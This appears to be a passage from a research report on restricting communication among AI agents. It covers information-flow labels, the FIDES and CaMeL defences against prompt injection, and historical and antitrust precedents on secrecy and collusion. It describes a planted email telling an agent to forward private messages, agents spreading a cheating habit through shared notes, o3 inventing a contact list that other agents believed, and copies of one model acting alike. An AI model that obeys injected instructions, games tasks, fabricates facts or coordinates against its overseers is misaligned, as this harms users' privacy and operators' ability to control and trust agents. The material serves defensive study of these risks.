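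David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed rules of this kind in 1973. Under their rules, a program may read only data at or below its own clearance and write only to places at or above it. Information can therefore flow upward but not downward. An AI monitor at the top could read everything but couldn't influence the agents below. An orchestrator that reads every worker's results couldn't work there, because the rules would stop it from sending instructions down.

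Information can also flow when nothing is sent. If an agent reports only failed tests, the others can infer from its silence that a test has passed. Denning calls this an implicit flow. In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined a stricter standard called noninterference, under which nothing that high-level users do can affect what low-level users see. For agents that choose partly at random, this would mean that nothing the high-level agents do can change the probabilities of what the low-level agents see.

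Noninterference is usually too strict for useful agents. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, note that enforcing it would essentially prevent an agent from using any tool that might write public data after using one that might read secrets. They therefore block only direct transfers of data, and accept that an observer could learn something from which tools an agent uses and in what order.

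### Three agents and two projects

Suppose agent 1 works on a payroll program, agent 2 works on a website, and agent 3 reviews the security of both. The software labels each piece of data with the projects it came from. An agent may receive data only if it is cleared for every project on the label, so agents 1 and 2 can each receive data from only their own project, while agent 3 can receive data from both. The software also labels agent 3's context and applies that label to whatever the agent writes.

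| What agent 3 reads | Label on its context | Who may receive what it writes next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A public manual | None | All three agents |
| Payroll code | {payroll} | Agents 1 and 3 |
| Website code | {payroll, website} | Agent 3 only |

Agent 3 then notices that both projects use the same faulty library. Agents 1 and 2 need to know, but the warning carries both labels, so neither may receive it. The software would also block a message that says only that the review is finished, because it can't determine which parts of the context influenced the model's answer and has to assume that all of them did.

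The operator could start a new session of agent 3 with an empty context, but the new session wouldn't know about the fault. Costa and colleagues mention a more permissive method, in which software identifies the inputs that mattered and has the model answer again using only those. The new answer may have fewer labels, but this wouldn't help here if the model needs code from both projects to explain the fault. In that case, a person has to approve the release by reading the warning, checking that it reveals nothing private about either project, and removing the labels.

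Labels grow quickly when agents work across many projects. If there are ten projects and an agent reads ten entries, each from a project picked at random, its label will list 6.5 projects on average. After 20 entries the average is 8.8, and few other agents will be cleared for every project on the label.

Reviewing releases can then take a lot of time. If 16 agents each request five releases a day and each release takes three minutes to check, the reviewer spends four hours a day checking them. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for reviewers, letting software handle low-risk cases, and testing reviewers with planted errors. Otherwise a tired reviewer may approve everything, and the labels will no longer restrict anything.

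### FIDES and CaMeL

Recent systems apply these ideas to language-model agents, mainly to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. For example, a user might ask an agent to send a manager a summary of recent emails, but one of the emails tells the agent to forward private messages to the attacker.

FIDES, developed by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, labels data by whether it is trusted and who may read it. Combined data is untrusted if any part of it is, and only people who may read every part may read the whole. If Ann, Bob and Cara may read one document and Bob, Cara and Dan another, only Bob and Cara may read a summary of both. Before the agent takes an action with consequences, FIDES checks that only trusted data influenced the decision. Before the agent sends data, FIDES checks that every recipient may read it.

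If an agent reads one untrusted email, its whole context becomes untrusted and many actions are blocked. To avoid this, FIDES stores the email separately and shows the agent only a name for it. The agent can use that name to forward the email without reading it. If the agent needs to know something about the content, it can ask a second model that has no tools, and can restrict the answer to a form such as yes or no. The operator can let the agent act on such an answer, since a yes or no is too short to contain an attacker's instructions.

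The researchers tested FIDES with GPT-4o, but without the restricted answers, on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. The table shows the number of successful attacks and the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| System | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unprotected agent | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 84% |
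| Labels and checks only | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 42% |
| FIDES with checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 50% |

Both protected systems stopped every attack, but FIDES completed 34 percentage points fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. Without its checks, FIDES let 21 attacks through, so hiding untrusted text did not stop every attack on its own. The policy was meant to block some of the lost tasks, such as banking tasks that required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. In other cases, GPT-4o mixed up the names of stored items. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised completion of the travel tasks from 41% to 68%, so current models would probably lose fewer tasks.

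Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL, another 2025 system, which separates planning from reading. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, one model writes a plan using only the user's request. A second model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted data. A program then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the rules before each tool call. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* also cites a 2026 paper by Foerster and colleagues on this approach.

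CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of the programming language Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that features Python still allows, such as code that inspects itself, make it hard to guarantee in advance where data will go, and proposes a simpler language built for security. Fixed plans also suit some jobs better than others. In 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 44% of its banking tasks, the right steps depended on what the agent found. A team writing software would probably be closer to the banking case, because the next step often depends on which test just failed.

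### When the spread is among trusted agents

FIDES assumes that the user's messages, the models and the descriptions of their tools are trustworthy, and that an attacker can tamper only with outside data. If one agent picks up a bad habit and writes it into the team's progress notes, a system built on these assumptions would probably label the notes as trusted, and the other agents could act on them freely.

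The operator could instead label data by origin. Costa and colleagues describe one version in which an integrity label lists everyone who could have contributed to a piece of data, and combining data combines the lists. An operator could then block anything that more than four agents could have influenced. But if 16 agents are arranged in a ring and each sends its neighbours an update every round, the label on each agent's context lists 3 agents after one round and 5 after two, so the software blocks every message from the third round on. In a mesh, every label lists all 16 agents after one round. The limit therefore stops ordinary teamwork as well as the spread of bad habits, unless someone keeps approving blocked messages for release.

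Releasing only small answers may also be less safe in this case. A yes-or-no answer can't contain an attacker's instructions, but it can still influence a habit, as the accepted-or-rejected label did in Vaid's experiments. If copies of a model already tend to take the same shortcut, the software may have nothing to block.

Labels are more useful once someone has found the problem. Suppose an operator discovers on Friday that agent 5 started cheating on Wednesday. The labels show which later entries agent 5 could have influenced, so the operator can remove those and restart the agents that read them. Reid and colleagues call this taint tracing and recommend it for finding the source of malicious instructions. It works best if the team was already divided, because in a mesh the list of suspect entries would soon include nearly everything.

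### The Australian report

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned, distinguishes between agents run by one organization, agents run by several organizations under shared rules, and agents in open environments. When one organization governs every agent, it can apply all the controls itself. For this case, Reid and colleagues put particular weight on typed forms, which they call structured handoffs. They also suggest:

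- giving each task and each client a separate context, and giving agents only data they are allowed to pass on;
- shortening the history of long discussions, and having agents answer before they see each other's answers;
- recording who created each shared file and on what evidence, so that agents can give more weight to verified files;
- checking authority again at each sensitive action, because a request from another agent doesn't prove that anyone approved it;
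- capping the number of subagents and how often they can call on outside services.

An incident from mid-2025 shows why the origin of shared files matters. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look it up. That agent created an empty file whose name suggested it contained the list, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Using models from different companies didn't stop the false belief from spreading, but a record of who created the file, and from what, could have exposed the mistake.

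The report suggests restricting agents to monitored channels, but lists this under systems shared by several organizations, where the purpose is to stop malicious instructions from spreading. It doesn't recommend removing links between agents inside a single organization. It discusses groups of agents developing their own goals only in the context of open environments, where it suggests monitoring whole populations of agents but says the infrastructure to do so doesn't yet exist. The closest failure it covers within a single organization is a gradual drift in shared facts and conventions, and the remedies it proposes are mostly checks against outside evidence.

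Reid and colleagues leave the choice of controls to each organization and acknowledge several gaps in the evidence. Tests of multi-agent systems mostly use simplified simulations, which may not predict what happens in real use. Companies rarely publish failures they catch internally. Tests of conformity measure how easily agents adopt a wrong answer, but not how hard it is to correct them afterwards. The companies Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected agents on purpose, so there is little practical experience to learn from. Even the case for structured handoffs is based more on evidence that free text goes wrong than on measurements of how much forms help, and most of the models Kostromin and colleagues tested did better with free text.

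## What happened when people restricted who could talk to whom?

Human organizations have long limited what their members may tell each other, mostly to keep secrets. The limits in the wartime atomic bomb project and in US intelligence agencies kept some information from some adversaries. They also hid dangers from people who could have acted on them and did little against trusted insiders. Research on product development also suggests that groups that rarely talk tend to build products whose parts are only loosely connected. Almost none of this evidence concerns the spread of shared habits, so it is a better guide to the drawbacks of restriction than to its benefits.

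### Each worker's own part

The Manhattan Project, which General Leslie Groves of the US Army ran from 1942, built the first atomic bombs. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the project's regulations had two basic rules. People could have only the classified information their jobs required. Managers also had to divide employees, as far as possible, into small teams that couldn't inspect or discuss each other's work.

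Civilian agencies had already compartmentalized the research, but the Army extended the practice to almost everything. It divided plant blueprints so that each person saw little of the whole. It didn't let suppliers make and assemble an item in the same place, and it split orders for raw materials among several firms. Officials gave workers at one uranium plant a plausible but false story about what the plant did.

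Sites could exchange information only under written agreements. In June 1943, Groves negotiated one with Arthur Compton, who headed the project's laboratory in Chicago, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb. It allowed only exchanges that would help the work at both sites, named the people who could take part, and ruled out some topics entirely, including production schedules. For the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago. The arrangement resembles agent groups linked through their leads, with an added rule about what each link may carry. Groves was the hub, and the Nuclear Museum describes him as the only person who knew about the entire project.

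Groves believed that the rules also made people more efficient, because they kept everyone on their own tasks. Many scientists believed the opposite. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that compartmentalization had delayed a key realization about uranium, and that the project could have succeeded 18 months earlier without it. Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, complaining that the policy was like working with "three hands tied behind your back". James Franck conceded that the officers had to be strict, but thought the policy had wasted talent and time. All of these people had a stake in the argument, and Szilard's estimate of 18 months is at best an informed guess, because nobody can test how the project would have gone under different rules.

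### Open exchange behind a fence

Oppenheimer wanted scientists to talk freely inside Los Alamos, and in return he accepted tight controls on what left the site. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, his June 1943 policy let people read secret documents if this would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. The policy didn't regulate conversation, though it urged everyone to think before speaking. The laboratory held a weekly colloquium on technical problems. Groves complained that it covered too much of the overall project, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians.

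In *Documents from Restricted Data*, Wellerstein calls the policy an attempt at a compromise between Groves's rules and the full exchange most scientists wanted. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details from Chicago and the uranium site at Oak Ridge, even though Los Alamos needed this information.

A story from Los Alamos suggests that people can work much more slowly when they don't know what their work is for. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls taking over a group of young Army technicians who ran calculating machines. Nobody had told them what the numbers meant, and they had finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the work, they began inventing better methods and working nights without supervision, and they finished nine problems in three months.

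That is nine times the earlier rate, and Feynman attributes the increase to explaining the work to the technicians. But the group had also changed leaders, after the previous one became absorbed in a side project and stopped supervising, and had learned to run two or three problems through the machines at once. The technicians may have found that method because they understood the work, but Feynman's account doesn't show how much each change contributed.

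### The danger at Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge was separating uranium-235, the kind of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Its staff kept mismeasuring their product, so the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting from Los Alamos. The Army objected at first because it wanted to keep Los Alamos's information in one place. Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle the purified material the same way.

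The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, and had concluded that the plant would never hold that much purified material at once. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are far more effective at splitting uranium. By Feynman's account, a dangerous reaction in water needs perhaps a hundredth as much material. The plant's designers had never heard of this, though people at Los Alamos considered it elementary.

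Feynman then inspected the plant and found the danger was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed large lots of boxes in one room, but not the boxes in the room on the other side of the wall. Checking each room separately would have missed the danger, because neutrons pass through walls.

A colonel wanted Feynman to tell the staff what to do without telling them why. Feynman answered that people couldn't follow instructions safely unless they understood them, and that Los Alamos wouldn't take responsibility otherwise. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Once the staff understood the physics, they set up groups to make their own calculations and began redesigning the plant.

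This is the same loss of context that led AI agents to carry out harmful fragments of a task, but here the rules kept people from learning about a danger they wanted to avoid. Instructions from Los Alamos could have covered the boxes Feynman saw, but not every arrangement the staff might later invent. The evidence is one participant's recollection, told decades later by a man who enjoyed a good story, and it concerns an accident that didn't happen. According to the Nuclear Museum, the project's injury rate was about 62% below that of private industry. Compartmentalization evidently didn't make the project careless about ordinary hazards, but it left staff unaware of one that only people in another compartment understood.

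### What secrecy kept in

No German or Japanese spy penetrated the project, according to the Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*. Keeping them out was the main purpose of the security system, but compartments may explain only part of this success. The system also included background checks, censorship, guards and undercover agents, and the authorities quickly caught most German spies in the United States.

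The Manhattan Project's secrecy did much worse against the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the theoretical division at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence details of the bomb's design. Theodore Hall, another physicist, and David Greenglass, an Army machinist, also passed on secrets from the laboratory. Declassified records revealed a fourth spy there in 2019, the Army technician Oscar Seborer, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Department of Energy estimates that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. The first Soviet device, tested in 1949, had almost the same design as the first American one.

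Oppenheimer's openness may not be to blame for this, since spies also operated at more restricted sites and Fuchs would have needed much of what he knew to do his job. Giving people only the information they need for their work does not protect against a spy whose work requires a great deal of it.

Secrecy can also give information away. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that British and American scientists had suddenly stopped publishing about nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin to warn him. This is an implicit flow in Denning's sense, since the absence of papers revealed what the censors wanted to hide.

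The Manhattan Project couldn't tell how well its limits on communication were working. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) reports that the project opened more than 1,500 leak investigations, and that most of the leaks security staff traced came from carelessness or ignorance. In *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, Aftergood (2014) quotes an internal history from 1944 in which officials wrongly concluded that they had stopped any substantial loss of information. An operator who counts blocked messages between agents could make the same mistake, because the count leaves out messages that got through unnoticed.

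### Need to know before September 11

American intelligence agencies kept similar rules after the war. Officials had to show a "need to know" before they could see a secret, even if they had the right security clearance. The 9/11 Commission Report describes how information about two of the hijackers, Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi, didn't reach people who could have looked for them.

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) tracked Mihdhar to a meeting of suspected terrorists in Malaysia in January 2000. It knew he had a US visa and later learned that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. On June 11, 2001, CIA and FBI analysts met in New York with FBI agents who were investigating an earlier al Qaeda bombing. One analyst showed the agents photographs from Malaysia, and the agents asked why they had been taken. She had read reports linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility, but the reports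 carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without permission, so she didn't mention them. A CIA analyst in the room knew about the visa and Hazmi's flight, but nobody asked him about them, and he believed he wasn't authorized to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. Mihdhar got a new visa two days later and entered the United States on July 4.

In August 2001, the FBI began searching for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who became one of the 9/11 hijackers. A criminal investigator in the FBI's New York office wanted to help, but an FBI analyst told him that the "wall" between intelligence and criminal work ruled this out. The 9/11 Commission found that she had misunderstood the rules, and that he could have joined the search using all the available information. The FBI instead gave the job to one agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, with 30 days to start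 work.

Officials therefore believed the rules were stricter than they actually were. They risked punishment for sharing too much but not for sharing too little, so sharing less was the safe choice for each of them. This kind of misremembering won't occur when software enforces the limits on agents.

The evidence about these events is unusually good, because the 9/11 Commission could interview the people involved and read their emails. It is much harder to know whether better sharing would have prevented the attacks. The Commission concluded only that, with more resources and a different approach, investigators might have found the two men. Some failures had little to do with secrecy. For example, several CIA officers opened a cable about Hazmi's flight and did nothing about it. The Commission warned that "information sharing" was too narrow a label for what went wrong.

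The 9/11 Commission objected to need-to-know mainly because the rule assumes somebody can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. The New York agents would have recognized the facility from an earlier case, but the people holding the reports didn't know that. The Commission proposed that agencies separate the content of each report from the details of how they obtained it, and circulate the content widely. Anyone could then ask for more, subject to access rules, and every request would be logged. A similar arrangement for AI agents would let each team search the others' short summaries and request the full text through a gateway.

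### More sharing, and a much larger leak

After the September 11 attacks, agencies opened more of their databases to each other. In 2006, the State Department connected a database of diplomatic cables to SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for secret information (The Foreign Service Journal, 2011). Takai and Ferguson (2011) told the Senate in their *Joint Statement for the Record* that this network linked about 2,000 locations and had 400,000 to 500,000 military users.

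In 2010, the website WikiLeaks published thousands of documents about the war in Afghanistan, about 400,000 reports from Iraq and the first of some 250,000 diplomatic cables. They all came from Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst who had copied them from the network. Defense Department officials Takai and Ferguson said a major contributing factor was the large amount of data available with little or no access control. Route Fifty's *DOD need for info-sharing speed backfired with WikiLeaks* (2011) reports that Ferguson also admitted the department had knowingly taken a risk for speed and flexibility.

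The number of readers matters so much because any one of them can leak the files. If each of 500,000 readers has a one-in-a-million chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 39%, compared with 0.5% for 5,000 readers.

In response, the Defense Department disabled copying to discs and drives on all but about 12% of the machines on the network, issued identity cards that showed who was reading what, and began to monitor for unusual behaviour. It mostly didn't cut off readers. Takai and Ferguson explained that the technology could restrict each user to certain data, but that it would be hard to decide what each role should see. Intelligence analysts would still need access to enormous amounts of data. Serbu reports that agencies continued to share sensitive data, while trying to direct it to people who needed it for their jobs.

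Restriction contributed to one disaster and openness to another, but we can't infer the best balance from these two cases. Each is a single event, and the harms were of different kinds. Both were also described by people explaining failures, while successful secrets and useful exchanges leave much less of a public record.

### Leaks and shared aims

Secrecy rules protect information from outsiders, while limits on communication among AI agents are meant to stop a disposition from spreading among insiders. One person with access can leak a secret, but a disposition becomes organization-wide only when most members have it. Compartments that fail to stop a single spy might therefore still keep a disposition out of most of an organization. The history of espionage can't confirm this, because nobody was measuring dispositions.

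Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass, however, all spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos at the same time, and none of them knew what the other two were doing. They acted alike because they had arrived with similar political sympathies, so keeping them apart wouldn't have stopped any of them. Only a handful of the thousands of people on the project spied, because people's backgrounds and loyalties vary. Copies of one model vary far less, so if a sympathy leads one copy to act, it could lead most of the others to do the same.

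The wartime case closest to a shared aim that nobody assigned is Szilard's petition in the summer of 1945, which asked scientists on the project to oppose using the bomb against Japan. About 70 of his colleagues in Chicago signed. He had to reach Los Alamos through individual contacts, and one of them, the physicist Edward Teller, declined in a letter that he copied to Oppenheimer. The aim spread within Chicago but made much less headway at Los Alamos, as one would expect in a sparse network. Teller also had his own reasons for declining, however, so the sparse connections may not have been the deciding factor. An operator might also regret such a result, because the aim that failed to spread was a moral objection.

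### Conway's law

Limits on communication may also shape what an organization builds. The programmer Melvin Conway argued in a 1968 article, *How Do Committees Invent?*, that organizations produce designs that copy their own communication structures. Others later named this Conway's law.

The argument starts from the fact that some parts of a large system must work together. Two parts can do this only if they fit at the point where they meet, called an interface. If different groups design the two parts, they have to communicate to agree on the interface. Every interface in the finished system therefore corresponds either to communication between two groups or to a discussion inside one group. Groups that never communicate can't have agreed on an interface, so their parts shouldn't depend on each other.

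Conway described an organization that assigned five people to write one compiler and three people to write another. The first compiler ran in five phases and the second in three. He concluded that because an organization's first design is rarely the best, it should stay flexible enough to change who talks to whom as its understanding of the problem improves.

The argument has a gap, because groups can make their parts fit without negotiating, by following a published standard or reading each other's finished work. Carlini's 16 agents sent no messages and still built one working compiler, since each could read all the code.

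### Testing the mirroring hypothesis

Researchers call the testable version of this idea the mirroring hypothesis. It predicts that ties between people, such as communication or a shared employer, will match the technical dependencies in their work.

In a 2012 article, Alan MacCormack, Carliss Baldwin and John Rusnak compared pairs of software products that did the same job. One product in each pair came from a company whose developers worked closely together, and the other from an open-source project with scattered contributors. For example, they compared OpenOffice's word processor, which a company had developed, with the open-source AbiWord.

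They measured how far a change could spread through each program. If file A uses file B, a change to B may affect A, and if B uses C, a change to C may affect both. The propagation cost is the share of all ordered pairs of files in which a change to the first could affect the second, directly or indirectly, counting each file as affecting itself. For four files in a line, each using the next, it is 10 out of 16, or 62.5%. Removing the middle connection lowers it to 6 out of 16, or 37.5%.

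In every pair, the product from the scattered contributors was more modular, by as much as a factor of six, meaning that a change to one part could affect fewer other parts. This strongly supports a correlation, but the cause could run either way. Volunteers who rarely meet may produce modular code, or they may be drawn to code that is already modular because they can work on one part without learning the rest. An earlier study by the same researchers also found that developers can change a design on purpose. After Netscape released its browser's code in 1998, a redesign quickly made it much more modular.

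Lyra Colfer and Baldwin reviewed the wider evidence. In a 2010 version of their review, 69% of 102 studies supported the mirroring hypothesis, and the rest gave it only partial support or none. Support was strongest inside single firms, weaker across firms, and weakest in open collaborative projects. The version published in 2016 covered 142 studies and reached similar conclusions. Such counts treat small and large studies alike, and researchers may be more likely to publish a match than a mismatch, so 69% isn't the probability that mirroring will occur in a new organization.

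The weak support from open projects is consistent with the results from matched software products, because the two kinds of study compare different things. Open-source programs can be more modular overall than commercial ones even though their contributors change closely connected files without talking to each other. Colfer and Baldwin explain that contributors can do this because everyone in the project can see the current design and act on it. The shared code takes the place of conversation, as a shared environment does in stigmergy.

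### Partitioned teams of agents

If mirroring holds for AI agents, an operator who splits 16 of them into four isolated groups should expect a program with four loosely connected parts. That could help, because modular code is easier to check and repair one part at a time, but it would hurt a program whose speed or safety depends on close coordination between the parts.

The operator also has to decide which agents can communicate before knowing which parts of the program will affect each other. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark described this problem in a 1990 study of firms that made equipment for printing computer chips. The firms' communication channels fitted their existing products. When a new generation of equipment kept most of the components but changed how they interacted, established firms repeatedly failed to see what had changed. A team of agents could make the same mistake if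 its permissions stay fixed while its program changes.

Mirroring may be weaker among agents than in companies, for two reasons. Agents usually share a code repository, as contributors do in the open projects where Colfer and Baldwin found the least support for mirroring. Copies of one model may also choose matching interfaces without discussing them, as they sometimes do with names. An isolated group might correctly guess what another group will call a function, but a wrong guess could go unnoticed until someone tries to join the parts.

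The experiments on AI teams described so far don't settle the matter, because they scored the teams' output without measuring how its parts depended on each other.

Researchers could test this directly by giving the same specification to many teams of 16 agents. In half the teams, agents could message anyone, and in the other half they could message only within groups of four. Within each half, some teams would share one repository, while agents in the others would see only their own group's files until the end. Researchers would then compare the propagation cost of the working programs and the number of programs that failed. If the message limits made programs more modular only when the repositories were separate too, access to files would matter more than conversation. In that case, an operator who wants a tightly integrated product could restrict messages and leave the code open, though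 habits could still spread through the code.

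## What do antitrust rules on information exchange show?

Competition law limits what rival companies may tell each other, because companies that know each other's prices and plans can stop competing without agreeing to anything. These rules are meant to stop members of a group from acting together, so they are a closer precedent for limits on AI agents than secrecy rules are. But they rely on each rival having something to gain from competing with the others, and agents working for one operator usually don't.

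### Prices on request

Suppose two shops each buy a product for 10 and sell it for 15. Either could win most of the other's customers by charging 14, but only until the other noticed and cut its own price. If the shops tell each other what they charge, each will notice a cut immediately. Neither then has much reason to cut its price, so customers keep paying 15 even though neither shop has promised anything.

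In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against 18 makers of cardboard boxes for exchanging price information. Together they had about 90% of the market in the southeastern United States. When one of them asked, a competitor would usually reveal the latest price it had charged or quoted to a particular customer, and it expected the same in return. The companies had not agreed on what to charge, and they could often have got the prices from customers. But a company that learned a competitor's price usually matched it, which kept prices within a narrow range even as they fell overall.

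Three justices dissented, pointing out that the number of producers had grown from 30 to 51 in eight years. They thought companies had used the information to win customers from each other. Justice Abe Fortas, who sided with the majority, cited more direct evidence. In some cases, prices fell exceptionally sharply after companies stopped exchanging them. This suggests that cutting a channel can restore independent behaviour, although the companies may have stopped talking because they had already decided to compete.

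In *United States v. Container Corp. of America, et al* (1970), a federal district court restricted one type of information rather than all contact between the companies. It barred them from exchanging their latest prices to identified customers if the purpose or effect was to stabilize prices. The Supreme Court had earlier allowed a more anonymous exchange in *Maple Flooring Manufacturers' Association v. United States* (1925), in which a trade association's secretary collected figures on members' sales, prices and stocks and sent back summaries that didn't reveal whose figures were whose.

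### How recent, how specific and how public?

In *Todd v. Exxon Corp* (2001), a US appeals court set out how courts assess exchanges of information between competitors. Fixing prices is automatically illegal, but exchanging information isn't, because it can also make a market more efficient. Courts therefore consider both the market and the information. An exchange is more likely to harm competition when a few companies dominate the market and their products are easy to compare. The risk is also higher when the data are current rather than past, and especially when they concern future plans. It is higher, too, when the figures are for individual companies rather than industry averages, and when they are private, since customers can use public figures to compare offers.

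The case was about 14 oil and petrochemical companies that allegedly shared salary data to hold down the pay of managers, professionals and technical staff. The court let the lawsuit proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true. According to the complaint, the companies discussed their salary budgets for the coming year and kept the data from employees. A consulting firm combined the figures, but companies could get results for groups of as few as three.

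Averages over small groups can reveal individual figures. Suppose someone can get the average salary for any three of four companies. The four possible averages add up to the total of the four companies' salaries. Subtracting three times one of the averages from that total gives the salary at the company left out of that average. An agent could do the same with a memory store that reports averages for any group the agent chooses.

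The companies also made their jobs easier to compare by matching them to benchmark positions at Chevron and agreeing on percentage adjustments for differences in responsibility. This complicates the case for having agents communicate through typed forms. A form leaves less room for persuasion than prose does, but a common format can make it easier for agents to check whether others are behaving as they expect.

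### One meeting can be enough

European law focuses on whether companies still decide independently. In *T-Mobile v NMa* (2009), the European Court of Justice said that companies may adapt to what they see rivals doing or expect them to do. But they may not contact each other, directly or indirectly, to reveal their intentions if the purpose or effect is to distort competition.

Five Dutch mobile phone operators met once, in June 2001, and discussed cutting the payments they made to dealers for signing up subscribers. As the European Court of Justice explained in *A single meeting between companies may constitute a concerted practice* (2009), companies may need regular meetings to coordinate many aspects of their business, but one meeting can be enough to coordinate a single aspect. The court also presumes that companies use what they learn from rivals unless they can prove otherwise. A cap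 on the number of messages between agents therefore may not prevent joint action on a simple choice, since a single word was often enough in the Stag Hunt experiment.

In a later case, 14 Portuguese banks had exchanged data every month for more than ten years, including planned changes to loan margins and each bank's lending in the previous month. In *The exchange of information over a period of more than ten years* (2024), the European Court of Justice said that such an exchange can be illegal even if it isn't part of a price-fixing agreement and nobody proves that it harmed competition. The information must be confidential and strategic, meaning that it could reveal what a competitor will do next. Past lending figures could qualify because a bank might combine them with other data to work out a rival's plans.

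The Portuguese competition court then upheld the case against the banks, but an appeal court closed it in February 2025 because the time limit had passed, according to Chambers' *Antitrust Litigation 2025* (2025). Lusa's *Portugal* (2025) reports that the Constitutional Court refused to revive the fines of €225 million. The banks therefore escaped the fines without a ruling that the exchange was harmless.

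### The health-care safety zone

US regulators once turned these tests into numbers. In policy statements for health care from the 1990s, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission described a "safety zone" for surveys of prices and wages. They would not normally challenge a survey that met these conditions:

- a third party ran it;
- the data that participants supplied were more than three months old;
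- at least five providers contributed to each published statistic, and none accounted for more than 25% of it;
- nobody could identify an individual provider's figures from the results.

For example, five hospitals that each employ 20% of the nurses could publish their average wage from four months ago. If one of the five employed 40% of the nurses, the average would fall outside the zone. The hospitals would then lose the assurance that regulators would leave them alone, though this wouldn't by itself make publication illegal.

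The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission followed in July. Doha Mekki, a senior Justice Department official, argued that machine learning and pricing algorithms had made old data more valuable to competitors, and that an intermediary could make an exchange more harmful. The agencies didn't replace the safety zone's thresholds when they withdrew it, so companies had to rely on case-by-case judgments. The thresholds are a useful example for designing agent systems, but regulators no longer endorse them.

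### Why delay matters

Suppose *n* equal companies share a monopoly profit of 1 per period, so each earns 1/*n*. One company secretly undercuts the rest and takes the whole profit for *L* periods, until the others notice. A price war then leaves everyone with nothing. Let δ be the discount factor, which is what a profit of 1 in the next period is worth today. Cooperating is worth (1/*n*)/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth (1 − δ^*L*)/(1 − δ). Collusion therefore holds only if 1/*n* ≥ 1 − δ^*L*, which means

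δ ≥ (1 − 1/*n*)^(1/*L*)

| Companies | Cheating noticed after 1 period | After 4 periods | After 12 periods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The longer cheating goes unnoticed, the more the companies must value future profits to keep colluding. If a period is one month and companies learn about each other only from the survey, cheating goes unnoticed for about four periods under the safety zone's three-month rule.

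Delaying information may not be enough to prevent collusion. At an annual interest rate of 10%, the monthly discount factor is about 0.992, so even eight companies could keep colluding with a year's delay. Delay matters more when the arrangement might end anyway. With a 5% chance of that each month, the effective discount factor falls to about 0.942. Two or three companies could then still collude with a four-month delay, but eight could not. With a 12-month delay, even two could not. Companies may also notice cheating sooner because they lose customers.

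Averages also make cheating harder to detect. If one of five equal companies cuts its price by 10%, the average falls by only 2%, and the others can't tell from the average which company made the cut.

### RealPage

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In the complaint published with *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), the Justice Department and several states alleged that RealPage pooled private lease data collected nightly from competing landlords and used it to recommend rents to them. The landlords could therefore influence each other's rents through RealPage without exchanging messages, much as worker agents in a star network can influence each other through the hub.

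The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the settlement with RealPage that it proposed in November 2025. RealPage's software would no longer be allowed to use competitors' private data when recommending a rent, with narrow exceptions. RealPage could still train its models on private data that is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases. Its existing models would not be allowed to distinguish areas smaller than a state, which the Justice Department notes is a broader area than the rental markets in its complaint. RealPage would also have to stop surveying landlords for private data and accept a monitor for three years.

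The distinction between using a model and training it also matters for agents, because a developer can keep teams of agents apart and still train later models on their records. The settlement lets the software use data from elsewhere when a building has too little history, but it can't use the same outside data for competing buildings in the same area. Otherwise, their rents could move together even though neither landlord had seen the other's figures.

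In its *Response of Plaintiff United States to Public Comments* (2026), the Justice Department continued to support its proposed settlement with RealPage after receiving eight public comments. Several states say the deal doesn't end their own claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court approved a settlement of nearly $360 million for renters in a separate case. These outcomes don't show whether the limits on data lower rents.

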